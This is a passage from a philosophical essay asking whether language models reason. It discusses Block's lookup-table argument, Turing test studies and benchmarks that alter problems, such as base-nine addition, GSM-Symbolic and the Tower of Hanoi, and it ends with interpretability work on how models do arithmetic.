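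The outputs *seem* to have meaning. Hattangadi and Schoubye compare them to an ant's trail that happens to look like an English sentence. We read the trail as if a competent speaker had written it, and they call the result *ersatz meaning*. This pretence is worthwhile with a language model, because we often learn something true.

Their view has the odd consequence that the 6 on the fixed display has a meaning, because a person put it there to stand for a number, while the stepwise model's 6, at the end of a page of working, has none. They would say that nobody intended that particular output. But a programmer who uses a search program to find the eighth perfect number doesn't know what it will print either, and the digits still refer to a number because she set the program up to print in ordinary notation. Similarly, the engineers who build a chatbot intend it to answer in English. Their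 intention won't settle the meaning of every ambiguous word, such as "bat", but it seems enough to give "6" at least derived meaning.

### Reasoning with borrowed meanings

Lucy might go on to think that whoever proved the incompleteness of arithmetic was a great logician, and conclude that Peano was a great logician. She got all her words from other people, and the only thing she learned from them about Peano is false. She has still clearly drawn an inference, so a reasoner doesn't have to be the source of the meanings she reasons with.

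A printed proof also gets its meaning from people, and each of its lines may follow from earlier ones, but the book hasn't inferred anything. A mechanism that produced the lines one by one wouldn't be inferring either if they were about numbers only because a reader chose to take them that way. Another reader could take the mechanism's "and" as "or", so its conclusion, unlike Lucy's, would depend on who was reading.

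So reasoning can be real where meaning is derived, provided that the borrowed meaning affects how the borrower uses the word. If Lucy's teacher tells her about Gödel, she will stop crediting Peano with the proof and will think she was wrong about the same man. The fixed display and the table can't do anything like this. The search program and the proof program treat their symbols as the programmer arranged, and nothing anyone later tells them about perfect numbers changes that. Their steps can still be valid, but we have little reason to say that the conclusions are theirs.

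Both language models can respond to correction, at least when the correction is in the text they are given. A model might answer 12 because it takes "perfect" to mean that a number's proper divisors add up to more than the number itself. If a user then explains how mathematicians use the word, the model may change its answer to 6. Hattangadi and Schoubye would say that this is still just one string of tokens affecting the next. Whether they are right depends on what happens in the model between the correction and the new answer.

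## Machines that give the same answers by different processes

A user who corrects a language model sees the correction and the new answer, but not what happens in between. Perhaps that doesn't matter if the answers are good enough, since we also judge other people's reasoning by what they say and do.

### Descartes's test and Turing's game

In his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes imagined a machine that looked like a person and asked how anyone could tell it was a machine. He thought it might well speak. Its maker could make it ask what you want when you touch it in one place, and cry out in pain when you touch it in another. But he thought it could never vary its words to respond to the meaning of whatever people said to it, which even the dullest person can do.

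Descartes also expected such a machine to do some things better than we do and to fail at others. He said that reason is a universal instrument that works in every kind of situation, whereas a machine's organs need a particular arrangement for each action. He therefore thought that, for practical purposes, no machine could have enough arrangements to act in all the circumstances of life the way our reason makes us act.

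Alan Turing turned a test of this kind into a game in *Computing machinery and intelligence* (Turing, 1950). A man and a woman, out of sight, give typed answers to an interrogator, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with the question of whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He thought that answering the original question by studying how people ordinarily use the words would make it a matter for an opinion poll. In most later versions of the game, the interrogator simply has to tell a machine from a person.

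Turing accepted that a machine might think so differently from us that it would fail his imitation game. The philosopher Ned Block (1995), in *The mind as the software of the brain*, takes him to mean that passing is enough for intelligence but not necessary.

### What happens when people play it

Machines have recently started to pass the Turing test. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had 284 undergraduates and paid online participants play 1,023 games. In each game, the interrogator chatted on a split screen with a person and a machine for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. In a later experiment with 205 people, every game lasted 15 minutes. Jones and Bergen told some of the language models to play a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They gave others only some background information and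 the instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human.

| Machine | Instructions | Picked as the human (5 minutes) | Picked as the human (15 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | Persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | No persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | Fixed rules | 23% | 17% |
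| GPT-4o | No persona | 21% | not tested |

Interrogators would pick the machine as the human half the time if they guessed. They picked GPT-4.5 with a persona more often than that, so they picked it more often than they picked the actual humans.

ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, imitates a psychiatrist by responding to the highest-ranked key word in what you type. In "My father is afraid of everybody", the word "father" outranks "everybody", so ELIZA may ask what else comes to mind when you think of your father. GPT-4o is far more capable but did no better in the game, so the game can't have mainly measured reasoning.

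The interrogators' own accounts support the same conclusion. They made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style. Some of the most accurate verdicts came from interrogators who judged a witness human because it *didn't* know something, so a machine that promptly supplied the eighth perfect number would probably have been identified as a machine. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's announcement of the study, Bergen says that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

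One could blame the interrogators, who were free to ask harder questions. There is some evidence that people miss detectable differences between human and machine answers. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed 3,824 people pairs of written answers to questions about short stories involving deception or irony. In each pair, one answer was by a person and the other by a GPT model. When the model was GPT-5, people scored 0.77 at finding the machine's answer and 0.27 at finding the person's, on a scale where 0 means guessing. GPT-5 scored about 2 on both tasks when it was the judge.

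The answers did differ, and a better judge could tell them apart, but the most informative differences were in punctuation and typing errors. A simple statistical model that used these and a few other features of the text, such as length and redundancy, sorted about 92% of the GPT-5 pairs correctly. These features have little to do with whether the writer had worked out why a character in the story was lying, so a machine can fail the test, as well as pass it, for reasons irrelevant to reasoning.

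### Block's machine

Someone who thinks behaviour settles the matter can do without a judge, and Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) makes this change on the opponent's behalf. Weizenbaum's secretary once asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to his program in private, and a machine's intelligence shouldn't depend on how gullible people are. Block therefore considers the stronger proposal that to be intelligent (in conversation, at least) is to have the *capacity* to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might say, which is close to Descartes's test. He even grants that we could define "sensible" without mentioning intelligence.

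Block then describes a machine that would pass the test without being intelligent. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had pointed out in 1956 that a machine could, in principle, store a response to every possible input. Block worked out how such a machine would handle a one-hour conversation.

A keyboard has a limited number of keys and people can type only so fast, so the judge could type only finitely many things in an hour. The programmers list every possible opening remark and write one sensible reply to each. Under each reply they list everything the judge could type next, write a reply to each, and continue until they have covered an hour of conversation. To keep the replies consistent, they imagine how Block's Aunt Bubbles would answer. If the judge asks her to explain general relativity, she tells him to ask her nephew, the professor. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of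 a juke-box." During the conversation, it finds what the judge has typed, prints the stored reply and waits for the next remark.

His argument against the behaviourist is then:

1. If intelligence were just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says, anything with that capacity would be intelligent.
2. The Aunt Bubbles machine has the capacity, for an hour or for any other fixed time.
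3. The machine isn't intelligent, because its programmers thought of every clever remark it makes.
4. So intelligence isn't just that capacity. It also depends on how a system produces its replies.

Block calls the conclusion *psychologism*. One system could be intelligent and another not, even if both would behave identically whatever people said to them.

Block accepts that there are many intelligent ways to process information, and claims only that playing back stored replies isn't one of them. He uses a story about Martians to answer the objection that this is prejudice in favour of minds that work as ours do. We trade with the Martians, read their journals and enjoy their films, and then psychologists discover that their minds work on quite different principles from ours. Block thinks it would be crude to decide that they had never been intelligent.

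The machine can't say whether it is still raining, because its programmers fixed its replies beforehand. A critic might say that this distinguishes it from a person, but a person in a windowless room can't say either, and the programmers could give the machine a camera and store a response to every possible sequence of images and words. *Other Bodies, Other Minds* proposes a "Total Turing Test" of this broader kind, in which the machine must match what we do with our bodies as well as our conversation, but concedes that no such test can guarantee a mind.

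A better objection is that the machine stops when its stored conversations run out, whereas a person with unlimited memory and patience could presumably go on forever. Block accepts this, but replies that a behaviourist can't use the objection, because saying what someone could do with a better memory requires separating her thinking from her memory, and that means examining what happens inside her. This seems right, and it also suggests that the machine lacks a process that could use more memory. Extra memory would let the search program's loop run further, but would only add empty rows to the machine's table.

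Premise 3 is about where the intelligence is. When the Aunt Bubbles machine gives a witty reply, a judge may conclude that somebody thought of it. He is right, because one of the programmers did, but he mistakenly thinks it happened inside the machine, during the conversation. Even if the programmers had reasoned carefully about every reply, the machine would only be looking up their conclusions.

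### How large the table would have to be

Suppose we want a table that gives the sum of any two ten-digit numbers. (A shorter number can count as a ten-digit one with zeros in front.) There are $10^{10}$ such numbers, so the number of pairs is

$$10^{10} \times 10^{10} = 10^{20}.$$

A computer that wrote a billion rows a second would take about 3,000 years to fill the table.

The method children learn at school needs a table too, but a tiny one. It has a row for each pair of digits, once with nothing carried and once with 1 carried, which makes

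$$10 \times 10 \times 2 = 200$$

rows. The row for 7, 5 and a carried 1 says "write 3, carry 1". To add two ten-digit numbers, one uses this table ten times, from right to left. For twenty-digit numbers the big table would need $10^{40}$ rows, while the small one still has 200 and one uses it twenty times.

A lookup table for conversation needs far more rows than one for addition. If a keyboard has 50 keys, there are $50^{50}$ possible messages of 50 characters, or roughly $10^{85}$. The observable universe is usually estimated to contain about $10^{80}$ atoms. The Aunt Bubbles machine needs a separate row for each possible first message from the judge, and after a second message of the same length it needs about $10^{170}$. The programmers can't leave out the gibberish, because the judge can type it. In Jones and Bergen's games, interrogators who said strange things or hit keys at random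 were among the most accurate.

So no one will ever build a machine like Block's, and any real machine that can hold a sensible conversation on any topic must work in some other way. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) describes how several writers used this point against Searle's Chinese room. They said that Searle tempts us to imagine something as simple as a giant table, which they agreed wouldn't understand anything. If we instead imagine a program small and fast enough to exist, we have to explain how it can produce so many sensible replies with so little memory and time. The natural explanation is that it represents concepts and can learn and reason.

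Aaronson finds this reply extremely interesting but doesn't commit himself to it. A program's size can be evidence about its process without being what makes the process intelligent. If a pupil adds up the numbers from 1 to 100 in five seconds, we can tell from her speed that she has a shortcut, but her speed isn't the shortcut. So the reply needn't imply, as it seems to, that a difference in size could itself make one of two programs with exactly the same answers conscious and the other not.

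Aaronson defends a narrower claim against the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued that mathematicians can see truths that no computer could. A table of all possible conversations is finite, so, mathematically speaking, there is a program that talks exactly as a person would. Anyone who thinks machines can never do this has to argue that every such program would be impossibly large, slow or hard to write, and nobody knows how to prove that.

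Descartes argued that a talking machine would need too many arrangements, one for each occasion, not that such a machine was a contradiction. His objection holds for a machine that looks up every answer in a table, but the 200-row method reuses the same few parts to give the right response on $10^{20}$ different occasions.

### What size and speed can rule out

A machine's speed can be evidence that it isn't running a blind search, just as its size can be evidence that it isn't using a table. The search program is only four lines long, but it needs about $N^2/4$ divisions to reach a perfect number $N$. That is 9 divisions for 6, as before, and about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ for the fifth perfect number, 33,550,336, which would take three days at a billion divisions a second. Reaching the sixth, 8,589,869,056, would take nearly 600 years at that rate. If a machine prints the sixth within a second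 and hasn't stored it, it isn't running that search. It might be using Euclid's rule, which gives the number after a few multiplications with $p = 17$.

Aaronson gives a similar example. A person sees straight away that you can't put 1,001 pigeons into 1,000 holes with at most one in each. A standard solving program, given the problem as a long logical formula, tries one arrangement after another for an astronomical number of steps. A program that answered quickly would have to exploit something general about the problem.

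This kind of evidence is easy to overrate. A four-row table that lists 6, 28, 496 and 8128 as perfect, with an instruction to say "not perfect" about anything else, is right about every number up to 33,550,335, yet it is no longer than the search program. The number of right answers matters much less than whether a short list could produce them. A table giving the *sum* of each number's proper divisors would need a row for nearly every number, because the sums rise and fall irregularly, whereas the search program computes them all with its one long line.

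Being compact doesn't make a machine a reasoner either. The 200-row adder is the sort of device Hauser's calculator might contain, and it fails Peirce's test of self-criticism as badly as the calculator does. ELIZA is compact too, at only about 200 lines of code.

Block would say that the size of his machine doesn't matter. He admits that it could never exist, but he is attacking a definition. If intelligence were simply the capacity to reply sensibly, an unintelligent thing with that capacity would be as impossible as a married bachelor, even in a universe with different physics. One logically possible case is therefore enough to refute the definition, even if no one could build it.

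I think this is right about the definition of intelligence. But when most of us ask whether an actual machine reasons, we want to know what its behaviour is evidence for. A table of $10^{85}$ rows can't exist in our universe, so a long and varied conversation is good evidence that the machine isn't using one. Block also raises a more realistic worry, about a well-funded version of ELIZA whose programmers thought of types of question in advance and wrote canned replies to fit them. Such a program could be small enough to build, and could do very well until someone asked it a type of question they hadn't thought of.

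### Where a language model falls

The table and the search program both print 6 for the smallest perfect number. If Block is right, how they get the answer can matter to whether they reason, even if no question we ask them ever reveals the difference. His argument counts against the table, which works like a very small Aunt Bubbles machine. It doesn't show that the search program reasons, because it rules out one process as enough for reasoning without establishing which processes are enough.

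A language model could store the answers to some questions and work out the answers to others. A model with a trillion weights would have to store a hundred million sums in each weight to hold the full table for ten-digit addition. If it reliably adds random ten-digit numbers without running code, it must have some method, though perhaps not the one we learn at school. But it could easily store a single short fact, such as that 6 is the smallest perfect number. The size argument therefore gives no reason to think that the one-pass model worked out its 6, even if it works out sums.

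People, too, memorize the multiplication table and use it to work out 56 × 83. Even the school method of addition consists of looking up sums in a small table, in the right order, while keeping track of what to carry. So having memorized a great deal doesn't count against a language model. It matters more whether the model can combine what it has memorized to answer a question that its training text doesn't answer. To test this, experimenters have to change the question so that the memorized answer is wrong.

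## Experiments that change the problem

An experimenter can keep the structure of a problem and change its names, numbers, length or rules. A machine with a general method should do about as well as before, while one that depends on having seen the original should do worse and may give the old answer.

| Change to the question about perfect numbers | Smallest such number |
|---|---|
| The proper divisors must add up to one *less* than the number | 1 |
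| The proper divisors must add up to one *more* than the number | None known |
| A number counts as one of its own divisors | 1 |
| A divisor counts only if it shares no factor (except 1) with the number it must be multiplied by | 6 |

The number 1 has no proper divisors, so their sum is 0, which is one less than 1. In the third row the answer is 1 again, because any larger number has at least 1 and itself as divisors, and their sum is already too large. The last row is a bad test, because the memorized answer happens to be right. Asking for the second such number would be better, because the answer is 60 instead of 28.

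Nobody has found a number that fits the second row, or proved that there isn't one. If a programmer changes `!= n` to `!= n + 1`, the search program will run for longer than anyone can wait. So a small change can turn an easy question into an open problem. Failure on a changed problem counts against a machine only if the new version isn't much harder than the old one, and many disputes about these experiments concern whether the new version was much harder.

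### Addition in base nine

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of 11 tasks. They call the new versions counterfactual because each drops an assumption that people normally make, such as that numbers are written in base ten. In base nine, the digits run from 0 to 8, and "10" means nine. To add 27 and 35 in base nine, we start with 7 and 5, which make twelve. Twelve is one nine and three, so we write 3 and carry 1. The answer is 63, instead of 62 in base ten. The school method works as before, with a table of 162 rows instead of 200.

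GPT-4, then the strongest model they tested, wrote out its steps and scored as follows.

| Sums | Base ten | Base nine |
|---|---|---|
| Two digits | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Three digits | 87.1% | 32.2% |
| Four digits | 83.4% | 14.6% |
| Two digits, after 16 worked examples | 99.9% | 88.4% |

To check whether GPT-4 knew what base 9 was, the experimenters also asked it which number comes after a given one (after 28 comes 30), and it was right 90% of the time. Difficulty doesn't fully explain the gap, because GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which hardly anyone uses.

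The last row of the table, however, suggests that GPT-4 did more than recite. Sixteen examples can't contain the answers to a thousand different sums, so GPT-4 must have learned something more general from them. Wu and colleagues emphasize that a gap remained, but they also say that reasoning and reciting can coexist in different proportions.

Another of their tasks was to judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises. When they rewrote the premises to contradict common sense, GPT-4's score fell from 98.8% to 82.7%. The drop is much smaller than in arithmetic, but more worrying for anyone who thinks the model was reasoning, because whether a conclusion follows doesn't depend on whether the premises are true.

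### Word problems with new names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, a more famous study, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 arithmetic problems for schoolchildren from a popular test called GSM8K and turned each into a template with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template in 50 ways and gave the resulting 5,000 problems to 25 models. In other versions, they added steps to the problem or a remark that sounds relevant but isn't.

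In a well-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The smaller kiwis still count, so he has 190. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant remark added |
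|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models can't reason logically and instead imitate solution steps from their training data. The table supports this much better for the two small models at the top than for the two at the bottom. GPT-4o's accuracy barely fell when the names and numbers changed, and o1-preview did well even with two extra clauses. Only the irrelevant remarks sharply lowered the accuracy of every model.

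Later work has weakened the first result. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the same models, leaving out OpenAI's. A model that does badly on one version of a problem will probably do badly on the others, so fifty versions of one problem aren't fifty independent pieces of evidence. After allowing for this, they found that only 8 of the 20 models did significantly worse on the new versions. For five of these eight, the drop was not significant under any of the four other prompt formats they tried, two of which asked for a Python function instead of a worked answer.

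They also found that the new versions tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, though Mirzadeh's team had tried to keep the ranges close. Some of the lost marks may therefore come from harder arithmetic. With only 100 original problems to compare against, a small drop would be hard to detect, so the other 12 models may also have been affected. But the re-analysis does show that the original result can't support a claim about language models in general.

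The result with irrelevant remarks has held up better. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) compares tempting remarks, like the one about small kiwis, with similar but neutral filler. When models wrote out their steps, filler containing a number lowered their accuracy by about 5 percentage points, and a tempting remark lowered it by about twice that. Filler without digits made no measurable difference. So about half of the drop from a tempting remark came from the presence of another number, and the whole drop was much smaller than in 2024. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change to the same 100 problems at increasing strengths. The stronger models mostly handled rewording and reformatting, and only GPT-4o-mini's accuracy collapsed under distraction.

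It also isn't always clear that the models were wrong. One of Mirzadeh's problems asks how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. Officially, the donation is irrelevant, but people don't usually put an "if" clause in a question for no reason, and many readers would try to use it too. The kiwi problem is a fairer test, but even there a pupil who has learned that teachers seldom include unneeded numbers might subtract the five.

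### The Tower of Hanoi

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. She may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks the puzzle takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so an experimenter can make it much longer by adding disks, without changing the rules or the method.

This was one of four puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*, by some of the same Apple researchers. Farajtabar's team gave each puzzle 25 times at each puzzle size to reasoning models from early 2025, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The models did well on puzzles up to a certain size and failed almost every time on larger ones. Near that point they began to write less before answering, although they were well below their output limit. Telling them the algorithm, so that they only had to carry it out,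 didn't help. The team concluded that such models lack problem-solving abilities that generalize.

The paper drew a quick reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose acknowledgments credit the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing. It argues that the tests failed to distinguish "reasoning from typing". Three objections are worth separating:

- *Output limits.* Ten disks need 1,023 moves, and a model may stop because the full list is too long to write.
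- *Impossible puzzles.* In another of the four, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river without any actor being left with someone else's agent. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, this has no solution, so a model can't be blamed for not finding one.
- *The form of the answer.* A model that loses its place in a long list of moves may still be able to write a program that prints the list.

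The program for the Tower of Hanoi is hardly longer than the search program:

```python
def move(n, start, spare, end):
    if n > 0:
        move(n - 1, start, end, spare)
        print(start, "to", end)
        move(n - 1, spare, start, end)
```

To move ten disks in the Tower of Hanoi, a recursive program moves nine out of the way, moves the largest, and puts the nine back on top. Someone who can write this program and explain it understands the puzzle, even if she would make a mistake somewhere in a thousand moves.

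Farajtabar's team answered the critics in a revised version of the paper. They dropped the river puzzles with six or more pairs, but pointed out that models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. They also reported that in the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, which takes 255 moves, the first mistake typically came around move 40, long before the models ran out of room. They argued that writing a program to solve these puzzles would prove little, because solutions are probably in the training data. That worry is reasonable for the Tower of Hanoi, but it would also apply to a person who had learned the solution from a book.

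A sudden collapse needn't mean that the method has changed, since small errors add up. If a solver gets each move right with probability 0.99, and errors are independent and never corrected, the chances of a perfect solution are

$$0.99^{31} \approx 0.73, \quad 0.99^{255} \approx 0.08, \quad 0.99^{1023} \approx 0.00003$$

for five, eight and ten disks. A graph of these would look like a collapse, although the solver is equally reliable at every step.

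This can't be the whole explanation, because the errors weren't spread so evenly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the ten-disk puzzle, but went wrong before move 50 with twelve disks and by about move 4 in the river crossing. The team suggests that larger river crossings are rare on the web, so the models had seen few examples. If so, the river puzzle is better evidence than the Tower of Hanoi that the models depend on familiar material, although the tower got most of the attention.

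Models that can't write anything down reach their limit much sooner. *Think Fast* (2026) measures how well models answer without written steps, as the one-pass model must. On questions where each step needs the result of the one before, the best models were reliable for only five or six steps. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 fifty copies of the same question raised its score on a causal reasoning test by about 20 percentage points, although the copies added no new information. Claude Opus 4.1 did worse with fifty copies. Perhaps the extra text gave Opus 4.6 more places to do its calculations. A model that scores low in a single pass may have a method but lack the room to carry it out.

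### Simulating a simple computer

Puzzles and school problems are all over the internet, so it's hard to be sure a model wasn't trained on them. Turing machines, the simple imaginary computers Turing used to define computation, avoid this problem because they can have endlessly many sets of rules. Wu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models*, used an even simpler equivalent called a tag system, which has a row of symbols and a rule for each symbol. Each step reads the first symbol, adds the symbols its rule prescribes to the end of the row, and deletes the row's first two symbols.

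Here are three steps of one of their examples, which starts with B A E E C:

| Step | First symbol | Its rule says to add | New row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | D | E E C D |
| 2 | E | D | C D D |
| 3 | C | E E E D D | D E E E D D |

The process stops if fewer than two symbols are left. A tag system with suitable rules can compute anything that an ordinary computer can.

They generated 100 such systems and asked models to carry out up to 30 steps of each. Accuracy fell as the number of steps grew, even for the best models. Replacing the letters with digits or punctuation marks hardly changed accuracy, which suggests that the models were following the rules rather than relying on familiar sequences of symbols. In this respect the result is more favourable than the one for addition in base nine, though the models tested were later ones.

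They also say that language models inevitably fail if the task goes on long enough, because they produce one token at a time. The results don't show this. A model that checked its row every few steps could correct some of its mistakes, and a person copying out rows by hand would also make an error eventually.

The test's connection to reasoning is less clear. Wu, Han and colleagues define computational reasoning as selecting the right rules and applying them faithfully, but in a tag system the first symbol determines which rule applies, so there is almost nothing to select. A short program could get every step right and be no closer than a pocket calculator to passing Peirce's test. A perfect score would show that a model can compute reliably by rules it has just been given. The table can't do that, but the computer running the search program does it with any program we load.

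### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small games that come without instructions, so a player has to try things to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, people can solve all of the games, while the best AI model scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026.

A score like that dates quickly, and it can also depend on the *harness*, the software that passes the state of the game to the model and carries out its moves. A model might do far better with a harness that lets it use its own maker's features for managing context (the record of earlier turns that the model can still use) than with one that treats all companies' models alike. A player who has worked out what a button does needs to remember it a hundred moves later, so better record-keeping may well help.

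The lower score seems fairer for comparing models, because every model gets the same harness. One could argue for the higher score when judging whether this model can work out unfamiliar rules. Peirce's comparison of a machine on its own with a person who has pencil and paper was unfair to the machine, and denying a model its usual means of keeping notes might be unfair in the same way. But if the maker's engineers designed features that select which discoveries to keep, they deserve some of the credit. A high score with either harness would make it hard to argue that language models succeed only on problems they have seen before, although companies can train their models on similar games once they know what the test is like.

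### Inference across subjects

Changing one problem at a time tests how far a single skill extends. Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, is more interested in how many subjects a system can reason about, and especially in whether it can combine them. Psychologists divide our abilities into domains such as number, location, and the behaviour of creatures with goals. Rothschild calls reasoning *domain-general* if it covers many of these domains and can combine information from several in one inference.

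He asked ChatGPT what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short. It replied that the table would tilt and that gravity would move the roll towards the lower side. The question needs some knowledge of furniture, shapes and gravity, and it is unlikely that anyone had written about exactly this situation. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Language models regularly draw fairly good inferences in a wide range of domains, and not just by memory.
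2. No AI system without extensive training on language does this, including systems that are superb at board games or at recognizing images.
3. The best explanation is that language leaves out most of the detail in a situation and keeps what matters to us, which makes general inference practicable.

To illustrate the third step, he points out that half a minute of poor-quality video takes about 2.5 megabytes, while all of *War and Peace* takes about 3. A system that tries to predict the next moment of a video has to deal with far more possibilities, most of them unimportant.

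Rothschild supports the first step by arguing that even a model that answered by reproducing stored text would have to choose which text fits a new question, and that this choice is itself a hard inference. Block's lookup machine avoids the choice only because it has a row for every possible question, which no real machine could have.

The first two steps seem right, though Rothschild deliberately sets a low bar for inference. He also says that language models are weak at careful logic and mathematics, which was truer of the models he had in mind than of today's. The third step is more doubtful. Text is compact, but it also contains an enormous number of inferences that people have already drawn, far more than video does. Language models may owe their breadth more to these many examples of human reasoning than to the compactness of language. Separating the two explanations would require training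 a model on text that describes many situations but never draws a conclusion about them.

### What failure and success can show

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, apply a distinction from cognitive science between *performance*, how well a system does on a task, and *competence*, the underlying ability. A model can perform well without competence, for example because it saw the test during training. It can also be competent but perform badly because of something else, such as a misleading question or a limit on length.

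Most adults would make many mistakes the first time they added in base nine. Wu, Qiu and colleagues hypothesize that people would add correctly if they had enough time to check their work. Hauser's rule is that we must put people to the same test, so we can conclude from GPT-4's score of 38.6% that it wasn't reasoning only if we would conclude the same about a person with that score.

The kind of mistake is often more informative than the number of mistakes. Someone who says that 27 and 35 make 64 in base nine has probably tried to follow the method and slipped. If she says 62, she has given the base-ten answer, and if she does so consistently, she is still adding in base ten. We learn much more from a machine that answers 6 to the first three questions in the table of changed definitions than from one that gets them wrong in three different ways.

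If a machine still answers correctly after well-chosen changes to the problem, that is good evidence that it uses a general method. But a programmer could easily adapt the search program to accept any condition on the sum of the divisors, and it would then pass many of these tests without taking any premises to support a conclusion. A general method might be enough for inference on Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account if it used the right kind of rule, but Boghossian would still want to know why the reasoner drew the conclusion.

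An experimenter can get a little closer to that by changing the premises and keeping the conclusion the same. In the logic task, Wu, Qiu and colleagues found that models were more often right when the correct verdict matched the model's own judgment of whether the conclusion was true. The models seem to have relied partly on that judgment instead of the premises, and to that extent they weren't inferring the conclusion from the premises. But a model whose answers always depended on the premises still might not meet the taking condition, since the depressive's gloomy thought depends on the thought before it without meeting that condition.

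## What happens inside a language model that does arithmetic

Changing the premises in a prompt shows whether a model's answer depends on them, but not how the model gets from the premises to the answer. It could get from 36 + 59 to 95 by carrying, by some other method, or by recalling the sum from its training text. Researchers can look for the steps directly, because anyone who runs the model can read every number in it. They call this work *mechanistic interpretability*. Millière and Buckner describe its aim as finding the *circuit*, the part of the network that is causally responsible for a piece of behaviour, and understanding what it computes.

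### Finding a feature and altering it

In each layer of a language model, an operation called attention moves information between the tokens' lists of numbers, and then many small units called neurons transform each list separately. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for *features*, which are patterns of activity that correspond to a single thing, such as Texas or a number ending in 9. They label a feature by looking at the passages of text in which it is active.

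Finding a feature shows that some information is in the network, but not that the network uses it. Suppose we add the line `m = n * n` to the loop of the search program. Someone who inspected the computer's memory would find the square of each candidate there, even though the program doesn't use the squares to find perfect numbers. If she overwrites `m` while the program is running, it still prints 6. If she overwrites `n` with 7, it carries on from 7 and prints 28.

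Researchers can overwrite parts of a network in the same way. Millière and Buckner cite a study in which erasing the information about whether a noun was singular or plural made the model worse at choosing a matching verb. This is better evidence that the model uses the information than just finding it there, although damage to almost any part of a machine can make it worse at something. A change that produces a *different* answer that the experimenter predicted, like the 28, is more convincing. A change that has no effect is harder to interpret, because the network may have a second route to the same answer.

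### What earlier studies found

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out in detail how a very small network did *modular addition*. This is addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. Their clock had 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112, and they trained the network on 30% of the possible sums.

The network treated each number as an angle. Take a whole number $k$ and let $w = 2\pi k/113$. The network computed the sines and cosines of $wa$ and $wb$ and combined them as in a formula from school trigonometry:

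$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb).$$

It then scored every possible answer $c$ by $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is 1 for the right answer and less for all the others. With $k = 1$, the right answer's neighbours on the clock score about 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from 1. The network therefore added the scores for several values of $k$, so that a wrong answer with a high score for one value had a low score for another.

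Early in training, the network had only memorized the sums it had seen. It began to get the other sums right much later, after the trigonometric method had gradually formed. It answered the training sums correctly in both periods, so nobody could have told from those answers when it switched from recalling to calculating.

Parts of such a network can also be useful for more than one task. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small model to add six-digit numbers, worked out its method, and copied the model's weights into a larger one. They then trained the larger model on 80% subtraction and 20% addition, and found that it used the copied circuits for both.

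Networks that learn from all kinds of text seem to be messier. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) studied several general-purpose language models and found many neurons that each follow a crude rule. For example, a neuron might become active when the result falls in a certain range and raise the probability of every answer in that range. No single rule is enough to give the answer, but together the rules usually make the right answer the most likely. The researchers concluded that the models neither recalled whole sums nor followed a single general method.

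### How one model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, computes a sum. Using a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, they built a *replacement model*, which uses 30 million features to imitate the original model's neurons. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature affects the others, dropped the weak connections and grouped similar features. The result is a diagram of the steps from prompt to answer. Because the diagram describes the replacement model, they treated it as a hypothesis about the original model and tested it by altering features in the original.

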